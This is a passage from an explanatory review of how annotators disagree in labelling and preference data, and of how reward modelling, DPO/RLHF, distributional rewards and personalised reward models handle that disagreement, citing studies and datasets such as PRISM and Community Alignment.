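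Of 950 disputed posts in the test data, 405 (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels. The annotators agreed that these posts were bad but disagreed about how bad. Annotators disagreed on 68% of posts with the final label "offensive", compared with 51% of hateful posts and 36% of normal ones. But "offensive" is the middle category, so annotators can disagree with it in both directions. Some of the difference would appear even if they all had the same standards and made random errors.

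The annotators also highlighted the words that led to their decision, which allows a better test for carelessness. If two annotators disagreed because one had misread the post, they should have highlighted different words. But among pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% shared more than half of their highlighted words. The overlap was about as large as among pairs who gave the same label, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

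This suggests that people saw the same evidence but judged it by different standards. It does not show that each person's standard stays the same over time. Muhumuza and colleagues say that three labels per post are not enough to distinguish different standards from noise, and nobody in their data labelled a post twice.

A model trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the unanimous test posts but only 58% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong about a post that was borderline between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was still 71%. Part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable, because the "correct" answer for a disputed post may depend on which three people happened to label it.

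### What age, gender and politics explain

If annotators do have different standards, facts such as age or gender might predict them. Saakyan and colleagues tested this on their eight datasets. Their model is like the one for the joke ratings but without the interaction, so a rating depends only on the rater's general strictness, the item's general severity and an error. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance in strictness by 5.25% on average. Adding the raters' cultural region in place of these reduced it by 5.08%.

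Demographics therefore left about 95% of the variation in strictness unexplained. Knowing a person's demographics reduces the typical error in predicting their strictness by less than 3%, since √(1 − 0.0525) is 0.973. A person's past labels are a better guide, and Saakyan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which raters' own behaviour predicted safety labels better than demographics did. But those labels are expensive to collect, and a developer has none for a new person.

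Earlier studies sometimes found larger demographic effects because they did not account for differences between individuals. Suppose ten women and ten men label 500 posts each, and one of the women is extremely strict. An analysis that treats the 10,000 labels as independent may find a statistically significant difference between women and men, even though it comes from one person. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender once its model accounted for differences between annotators and between tweets.

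In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reached a similar result for two datasets of harmful language. When each annotator had their own baseline, no characteristic such as age, gender or education had a clear effect on its own. Some effects appeared only in combination with the text. In one dataset, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' labels more than younger annotators' labels.

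Such combinations can cancel out in a measure of strictness. Maurer and colleagues describe a study by Maarten Sap and others in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other people did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. Averaged over both kinds of post, these annotators might look about as strict as everyone else. The 5% figure covers only general strictness, so it could understate how much politics or ethnicity explains ratings of particular items.

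Even a real difference between groups is a poor guide to any one member's view. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring a person's view from their group's average. Suppose that 60% of older annotators and 45% of younger ones find a joke offensive, and that the two groups are the same size. Guessing that all the older annotators and none of the younger ones are offended would be right 57.5% of the time. Guessing that everybody is offended would be right 52.5% of the time, so knowing people's ages adds only 5 percentage points.

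Group differences can still affect what a filter misses. One comment in D3CODE attacked the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values that emphasise self-expression considered it harmful, but all five from countries with more traditional values did. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that for roughly 10% of items, exactly one of four such cultural groups would judge the content unsafe.

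Some of the disagreement in that estimate is probably due to chance. The method accepts groups with as few as three votes, and counts an item when it is more likely than not that one group's majority finds it unsafe and the other groups' majorities find it safe. If two groups of three people voted by coin toss, an item would meet this test 22% of the time. Chance should matter less in the real data, because most items are not so evenly balanced and many had more votes, but a stricter threshold still cut the share to about 3%.

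### Labels settled by a rule

Some disagreements come from mistakes or inattention rather than different points of view. An annotator may fail to find the subject of a Latin verb, and a rater may call every conversation safe without reading any of them. Asking that rater to label the same conversations again would not reveal the problem, because the answers would be identical. Researchers therefore have to check that raters are paying attention before looking for stable personal views.

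Developers can also decide in advance how to treat disagreement. In a 2021 paper on subjective language tasks, Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen, Dirk Hovy and Janet Pierrehumbert distinguished two ways to collect labels. Under the descriptive approach, annotators give their own opinions, and the developer wants to know how those opinions vary. Under the prescriptive approach, annotators apply the developer's rules, and disagreement means someone made a mistake or the rules are unclear.

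A rule can produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. If the guidelines exclude insults aimed at a generation from hate speech, Ana and Ben will both label "I hate boomers" as not hateful, even if Ana privately thinks it is. That suits a company that has to enforce one policy for all its users. But the labels then record the policy, and a developer who treats them as public opinion will overestimate how much people agree.

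Many datasets don't make clear which of the two they are meant to collect. DICES was designed to capture diverse opinions, but its raters judged whether a chatbot had broken rules, including one against engaging in or downplaying controversial topics. A rater who says "no" may be ignoring the rule or may not find the topic controversial. More detailed rules would remove some of this uncertainty, but someone has to choose them, and a different choice can change a post's label.

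## What pooled training does to disagreement

Chatbot developers usually ask annotators to choose between two answers instead of labelling each one. The reward model fitted to these choices gives each answer a single score, even when annotators disagree about which is better.

### Fitting one reward to many people

The standard model of a comparison comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that someone chooses answer *a* over answer *b* as

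$$P(a \succ b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

where *r* is an answer's reward and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by maximising the sum of log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over all comparisons. In practice, a neural network computes *r*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on the same formula.

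Suppose that 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Everyone sticks to their ranking, and annotators compare every pair equally often. If A's reward is set to 0, the best fit gives B a reward of 0.53 and C a reward of −0.99.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
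| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |

The model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although 55% of annotators prefer A. More data would not help, because these figures are already for unlimited comparisons. No set of three rewards can match all three results, because B and C would need the same reward to match the two 55% results, but everybody prefers B to C.

### Why the fitted order follows the Borda count

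At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P_{\text{actual}}(a\succ b)$$

Answer A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C, for a total of 110%. The predicted win rates, 37% and 73%, have the same total. An answer's predicted total rises with its reward, so an answer that wins more comparisons overall must get a higher reward.

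An answer's average win rate is called its Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Here B scores 72.5%, A 55% and C 22.5%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the data are unlimited and the model can represent any set of rewards.

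B may still be a reasonable choice. A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but A is also the last choice of 45% of people, while nobody ranks B last. If everyone values their first choice at 2, their second at 1 and their last at 0, B has an average value of 1.45 and A only 1.10. But if the majority values A at 10 and B at 1, A's average rises to 5.5 and B's stays at 1.45. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the data can't show which answer has the higher average value. In both cases, it is still wrong to predict that most people would choose B over A.

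The influence of C is harder to defend, since C is nobody's favourite. If annotators never saw C, A would win by 55 to 45. When A and B are sampled equally often, B wins if C makes up more than a tenth of the sampled answers, and A wins if C makes up less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, A would win if enough of A's supporters, a little over 35% of all annotators, falsely claimed to prefer C to B.

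In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions to check how often real opinions are this sensitive. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). The respondents had not compared pairs of options, so these figures depend on the model the researchers used to turn survey answers into rewards.

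Pooling ranks answers by their average value when people's departures from that average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness might roughly meet this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case that doesn't, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority needs that information badly. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out.

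### What a 50:50 split can hide

Suppose annotators split evenly between a teasing retirement toast and a polite one. They might all be indifferent and pick at random, or half might always choose the teasing toast and half the polite one. In both cases, the reward model gives the two toasts equal scores, and a million more choices from new people would still split evenly.

Asking each person twice can separate the cases. If *q* is one person's probability of choosing the teasing toast, the share of people who choose it both times is

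$$E[q^2]=\big(E[q]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

When everyone is indifferent, each person's *q* is 0.5, the variance is 0, and 25% choose the teasing toast twice. When half the people always choose it and half never do, each person's *q* is 1 or 0, the variance is 0.25, and 50% choose it twice. As with repeated ratings, people who remember their first answer may repeat it and so appear to have firmer preferences than they do.

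Shirali and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons are not enough in general to learn which answer has the highest average reward, even when there are only two answers and two types of people. A second choice from the same person lets a developer estimate how much people's preferences vary, which they use to correct DPO, though this doesn't fully solve the problem. The two choices can concern different prompts, because the method trains a model to predict pairs of choices by the same person. A developer may therefore only need to record which choices came from the same annotator.

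How consistently someone chooses is still a poor guide to how strongly they feel. Someone may choose the polite toast every time but not much mind hearing the other one.

### How far average welfare can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this missing information can cost. They assume that each person assigns every possible answer to a prompt a value *u* between 0 and 1, and chooses *a* over *b* with probability

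$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$$

The number β is the same for everyone and describes how reliably people choose what they value more. Someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 5. A method's distortion is the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value that the method achieves. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations, with unlimited comparisons. If each person gives only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

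$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5, and about 5 when β is 10. When β is 5, even the best method may reach only 39% of the achievable average.

The bound gets worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistent choices help show how strong a preference is. A person with a slight preference will sometimes choose the other answer. If people always choose what they value more, slight and strong preferences look the same.

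To see how the loss arises, let β be 5. Suppose that 32% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 68% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.2. Every comparison then splits 50:50, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers. But A's average value is 0.32, which is 2.3 times the average of 0.14 for each other answer. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the value the majority gives the other answers falls from 0.2 towards 0 and the group sizes change to keep every comparison even.

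Training usually keeps a model close to an original version, the reference model, and this restriction affects the bounds. The table compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on a reward model, with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. In this analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

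| Method | Distortion with no restriction | Distortion when the model must stay close to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least *D* | At least *D* |
| Nash learning | *D* | *D* |
| RLHF and DPO | At most *D*², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

If people give two or more comparisons each, the lower bound still holds for any method that rarely chooses an answer that loses a majority vote against each of the others. That includes RLHF and Nash learning.

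The exponential result requires a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model tends to give. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the reference model almost never produces. The fitted rewards are accurate for comparisons with C but put A and B in the wrong order. The trained model has to stay close to the reference model, so it can only choose between A and B, and it picks the worse one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get without the mismatch. If answers are paired for comparison more or less often than chance would pair them, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed β.

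Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but it isn't better for every population. In the example with 55% and 45%, it would always give A, because A beats both rivals. If the gap in value between people's first and second choices equals the gap between their second and third, B has a higher average value than A, and RLHF finds B.

Shirali and colleagues describe a less extreme failure. Three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths as follows:

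| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest reward despite having the lowest average. The paper calls this "mediocrity promotion". But a developer who wanted to avoid giving anyone a summary they value at 0 would also choose the medium one, so this result is a fault only if the goal should be to maximize the average.

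### How a small majority becomes a fixed answer

After fitting the rewards, developers usually train the model to maximise

$$E_{\pi}[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π gives the trained model's probability for each answer, and π_ref gives the reference model's. The KL divergence measures how far π differs from π_ref, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The best π multiplies π_ref for each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

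A weak penalty can make the trained model almost always give an answer that only a narrow majority of annotators prefer. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and annotators prefer one by 55 to 45, the reward gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. The trained model then gives the more popular answer 55% of the time when the penalty weight λ is 1, 88% when λ is 0.1, and 98% when λ is 0.05.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained copies of three language models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly on questions where they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Briefly training Llama 3.1, an open model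 from Meta, to identify both sides raised its rate of following such instructions from near zero to over 90% and largely preserved its default preference for the trained side. All the training examples in the main experiments favoured one side, so the results show what can happen once a view has won, but not how a model responds to examples split 55:45 between two views.

### Experiments with pooled feedback

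In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how choices about annotators and their ratings affect a trained model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each person rated five responses, and about three people rated each response. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of up to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the data.

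Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on the ratings of liberals instead of conservatives, or of white instead of Black participants, raised emotional awareness scores by about 5 points. These effects are modest. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so a model trained on one group's ratings still combines conflicting judgments.

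The treatment of disagreement mattered more:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging, which also leaves only one number per response, did about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may come from retaining how toxic people found a response overall, without any record of who disagreed. Keeping only unanimous responses also discards most of the data. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, scored the results, and a lower toxicity score does not show that the trained model represents more people's views.

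Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether alignment training (training on human or AI preferences) makes a model's concepts more uniform. They compared pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one with this training and one without, prompting each to simulate many people. In one task, each simulated person twice chose a colour for words such as "chalk" and "obligation". To separate lasting differences between people from noise, they compared the distance between one person's two choices with the distance between different people's choices. Their measure of lasting differences was 15.8 for real people and much lower for every model. Alignment was associated with a further drop of about 0.5, which is small compared with the human figure.

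The other task repeated Marti and colleagues' comparisons of animals and politicians. There, alignment lowered by about 8 percentage points the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one version of a concept, though the Gemma models were an exception in some settings. Only one of the five pairs included a model trained on human preferences, while the others used AI feedback. The researchers excluded the unaligned partner of the human-preference model because it gave too many invalid answers. The study is therefore weak evidence about pooling human judgements in particular.

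Other stages of training can narrow a model's answers more than preference data does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning after each stage of training the open Olmo 3 models. A version trained for step-by-step reasoning lost 62% of the original diversity while learning to imitate examples from two other AI models, and only another 4% during preference training (DPO). A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% and then 23%. Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. On one programming benchmark, only 38% of the drop came from correct answers becoming more alike.

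*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that imitation training can make answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It also cites evidence that annotators favour answers to which a model already assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. This shared preference for conventional answers would narrow a model's output even if the annotators never disagreed.

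### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that sharply divides people will win about half of its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, whereas a mediocre answer beats the bad ones and loses to the good ones. Comparisons with other answers can therefore hint at a division that a single 50:50 result hides. The hint depends on the formula's assumption that people's reactions to the two answers are independent, even though the same person judges both.

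The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which annotators judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion applied. They scored each answer by the lowest 1% of its predicted range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% under this more cautious scoring. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The loss could be larger for humour, because scoring by the worst reactions penalises any joke that a few people hate.

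### Learning from agreement

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can recover the average reward by asking someone of every type about each pair and training only on unanimous results. With independent choices, the odds of a unanimous vote for *a* against a unanimous vote for *b* are

$$\prod_u e^{\,r_u(a)-r_u(b)}=e^{\sum_u \left(r_u(a)-r_u(b)\right)}$$

so they depend only on the sum of everyone's reward differences. In a test with three simulated types who liked different lengths of text, this raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and a DPO model's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

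The method wastes a lot of data. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any direct training method of this kind that is sure to find the best policy must discard every comparison with a disagreement. Their simulation drew new choices until all three types agreed, but real annotators with firm opinions might never agree. In the example with three answers, comparing A with B would never produce a unanimous result. Unanimous data also gave the worst results in Ali and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment did not ask someone of every type about each response.

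### Protecting the worst-off group

Some developers might prefer to maximise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off (max-min). Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons cannot identify that group. Suppose Ana values answer X at 3 and Y at 0, and Ben values X at 0 and Y at 2. Adding 10 to both of Ben's values would not change any of his choices, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two values. But Ana would then be worse off than Ben under either answer, so the max-min answer would be X. If 10 were added to Ana's values instead, it would be Y. The average favours X in both cases. A developer who uses max-min therefore needs information from outside the comparisons about how well off each group is.

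*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures distortion for each group by comparing the group's results with the best fixed mix of answers for that group. Its method extends the optimal bound *D* to every group at once, even when groups overlap, by training one model that takes a user's group memberships into account. Distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer that the model is free to give. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

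The method requires knowing each user's groups during both training and use. Small groups need large datasets, because the error depends on the number of comparisons from each group. A group that makes up 1% of users requires a total dataset ten times as large as one that makes up 10%. Group membership also has to predict what people want, but in Saakyan and colleagues' study, age, gender and ethnicity were weak predictors of how strictly people judge harmful content.

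### Giving several views

A model can also present several views in one answer. For example, it could say that some colleagues would find the toast affectionate and others would find it insulting. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this Overton pluralism and say that it requires evidence that real people hold the views presented. Only 4 of the 29 studies that met their criteria took this approach, and none of the four ran separate checks for countries or subgroups. These answers are longer, and someone has to decide which views to include. A content filter can't use them because it must either remove a post or leave it up.

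Another option is to vary the view from one answer to the next. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the KL penalty makes models favor majority opinions too much. The penalty combines a term that keeps answers varied with one that keeps them close to the reference model. Slocum et al. weight the two terms separately and report that the resulting models represent a wider range of views.

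Dierking and colleagues let the developer set a target share for each view. The best solution leaves the mix of answers within each view unchanged and gives view *s* a share proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where *p* is its share under ordinary training, *q* is its target share, and α sets the strength of the correction. With shares of 88% and 12%, a target of 55% and 45%, and an α of 0.5, the result is about 75% and 25%. In a preliminary test, the method trained a model towards one side of a cultural difference while moving its mix of views on another difference closer to the target. The developer has to choose the target, and rely on an AI judge to classify the views.

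A model can match the overall result perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a certain option. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%.

Varying the answers at random may also please fewer people. Suppose 55% of users want one answer and 45% want another. A model that gives the two answers at random in those proportions will match a user's preference 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while a model that always gives the majority's answer will match it 55% of the time. To do better with a single answer, the model needs some information about the user.

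## Models that learn each person's judgements

A chatbot that knew who was listening could offer Ana the teasing toast and Ben the polite one. How much this helps depends on how firm their preferences are. Let *q* again be one person's probability of choosing the teasing toast. As Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show, choosing a toast separately for each person can please people this share of the time:

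$$E\big[\max(q,\,1-q)\big]$$

If half the guests always prefer the teasing toast and half never do, choosing a toast for each guest matches their preference 100% of the time, compared with 50% for the best single toast. If every guest is indifferent and picks either toast half the time, both figures are 50%, because there are no individual preferences for a personal model to learn.

### Shared features and personal weights

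Instead of one score for everybody, most personalised models give an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a separate score for each user *u*:

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u^{\top}\phi(x,y)=\sum_k w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

The features φ describe the answer and are the same for all users. The weights *w* measure how much one user likes or dislikes each feature. For example, the features might be teasing and length, with the teasing toast lasting two minutes and the polite one lasting one.

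| | Weight on teasing | Weight per minute | Score of teasing toast | Score of polite toast | Chance of choosing the teasing toast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| Ben | −2 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | 8% |
| Average weights | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

The same two features describe both Ana's and Ben's tastes, so they share a space but have different positions in it. The average of their positions describes someone who doesn't care about teasing at all.

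Developers first learn the features and the weights together from many people's comparisons, each labelled with its annotator. For a new user, they freeze the features and fit only the weights by ordinary logistic regression, which needs little data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) collects a new user's comparisons in rounds and updates its estimate of the weights after each round.

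Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the data don't determine the individual features. A developer could replace teasing and length with two mixtures of them, adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and get exactly the same predictions, so only a person's overall direction of preference has a fixed meaning.

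These models also assume that one shared set of features can describe everyone's judgements. Suppose Cleo dislikes any toast that mentions the retiree's age. If none of the learned features captures whether a toast mentions age, no set of weights can represent her preference. The model will treat her choices as noise, or attribute them to a feature that often goes with age jokes, such as teasing.

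### Four ways to represent a person

One approach gives each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared text model. A similar approach gives each annotator an embedding that feeds into a common output layer. To add a new user, the developer has to collect labels from them and train a new head or embedding. Parappan and Henao (2026) write in *Labels have Human Values* that such methods work poorly for people who were not in the training data. A new head also cannot recover details that the shared text model discards.

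Variational preference learning instead uses one network to turn a user's comparisons into a short code, called a latent user variable, and a second network to score answers using that code. The first network can produce a code for a new user from a few comparisons, without further training. The second network can represent tastes that a weighted sum cannot, such as liking teasing only in short toasts. But it has learned what codes mean only from its training users, so it will probably treat someone with very unusual tastes like the training user whose comparisons are most similar.

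A third approach, PAL, treats each user as a mixture of types. Each type has an ideal point in a space of answers, and a user's ideal point is a weighted average of these. The model scores an answer by its distance from the user's ideal point. It estimates a new user's weights from their comparisons of answers. Because the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, a user's ideal point always lies between those of the types. With three types, it lies within a triangle, and the model places anyone with a more extreme view on the triangle's edge.

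*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes both of these methods and proposes a low-rank model, which uses the formula above with a small number of features. A new user again supplies a few comparisons. Each user's weights must also be non-negative and add up to 1, so with only one feature, the model's scores are the same for every user. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one person can reward what another penalises. In a test with simulated users, a model with one feature and signed weights predicted 89.0% of choices, and a model with two features and LoRe's weights predicted 88.8%.

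After five choices, many different sets of weights would fit Ana's answers about equally well, so a single set doesn't show how little the model may know about her. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises low-rank methods for ignoring this uncertainty and for fitting each user without using patterns common to many users.

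No approach is clearly best. On three recommendation datasets in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), the latent-variable method did best among the reward models that split taste into shared and personal parts. The paper's own method matched it without any labelled comparisons from the user. Larger models aren't reliably better. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 20 billion parameters scored below versions with 7 billion and 1.8 billion.

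### Simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated raters. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and made each rater like or dislike each property. Given ten choices from a new rater, the model predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary model, trained on all raters' choices pooled together, did not improve its predictions, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance.

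These raters suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums of a few shared properties, and they never change their minds or select an answer by mistake. Few people choose answers by counting adverbs, which may also explain why the language models could not guess the pattern.

The paper's theory helps a developer decide how many people to ask. For a given model, it limits how far the average error on the training data can differ from the average error on new people. With *m* raters who each judge *n* pairs, and *m* large, the limit is roughly

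$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)}$$

where *W* is how much the error varies within one person, *B* is how much it varies between people, and *g* depends on the confidence required. More comparisons per person shrink only the first term. If *W* and *B* are equal, 1,000 comparisons from 50 people give a limit about three times as high as 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people. However, someone who makes a single choice reveals almost nothing about their own weights. To learn good features and check that the weights work, a developer needs many people and several comparisons from each.

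### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM, the set of rated chatbot conversations mentioned earlier, was an early dataset for learning individual judgements. Its participants came from 75 countries and discussed topics such as abortion and religion, but the median participant had only six conversations. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset covering about 15,000 people in five countries, with a median of 26 conversations per person. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so differences between their judgements of the same prompt cannot come from having asked different questions.

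Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted new users' preferences better than earlier methods did, but a formatting error had inflated the reported accuracies. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general reward model it starts from. LoRe's creators confirmed the cause in correspondence.

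Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation:

$$w_u=\bar{w}+\delta_u$$

For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the general reward model. Removing the personal part by setting every δ to zero changed the full model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the test to the people with the most data made no difference.

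The researchers also tried the model on 60 people it had not been trained on:

| Comparisons from each new person | Common weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With little data, the personal weights mostly fitted noise. With more, they came close to the common weights but never beat them.

A method that cannot detect personal taste would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on PRISM data altered so that half of the users preferred one direction and half preferred its opposite. With 15 comparisons per person, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore probably doesn't contain two large groups with strongly opposed tastes along a single direction. It could still contain weaker differences, or differences that the underlying text model doesn't record.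 The study also doesn't report a personal noise ceiling, which is how often people would repeat their own choices. If they would repeat only about 70% of them, a model that predicts 67% has little room to improve.

### A personal preference that people can read

Some personal differences do show up in Community Alignment. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that a person can understand. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of paired answers. This kind of network rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, in this case about four of 32 for any pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

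These features captured about two thirds of what a full reward model could predict. When annotators explained a choice, their explanation matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The researchers then let each annotator *a* have a personal weight on a feature *j*:

$$\beta_{j,a}\sim N(\beta_j,\,\tau_j^2)$$

Here β_j is the average weight, and τ_j is the spread of people's weights around it. The largest spread was 0.42, for preferring paragraphs to bullet points, and the next largest was 0.22. Most annotators preferred bullet points, but the model estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

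Learning this one weight from up to 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions for their other conversations. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks preferred answers above rejected ones, rose by up to 1.1%. The gain grew with the number of conversations, and appeared after fewer conversations when the researchers picked ones in which the two answers clearly differed in format.

This small gain does not really contradict Eldagla and colleagues' study, which found none. Movva and colleagues fitted a single number per person, for the feature on which people differed most, and kept it close to the average unless the data clearly supported a different value. This method can fit much less noise than a free set of weights can. But the clearest personal taste they found concerns layout, which is little evidence of whether Ana and Ben understand an answer differently.

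A dataset also cannot reveal a person's preference about something that never varies between the answers they compare. If both answers in every pair assume a secular outlook, the comparisons cannot show that Ben wanted a religious one. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and those answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model refuses. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ more in content.

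### People who disagree with the rest

A model can perform well on average and still predict some people's ratings badly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of individual ratings. Some algorithms had a separate head for each annotator, some used patterns across people and items, and some just predicted averages. For each annotator, the study measured how often other people rated the same text differently.

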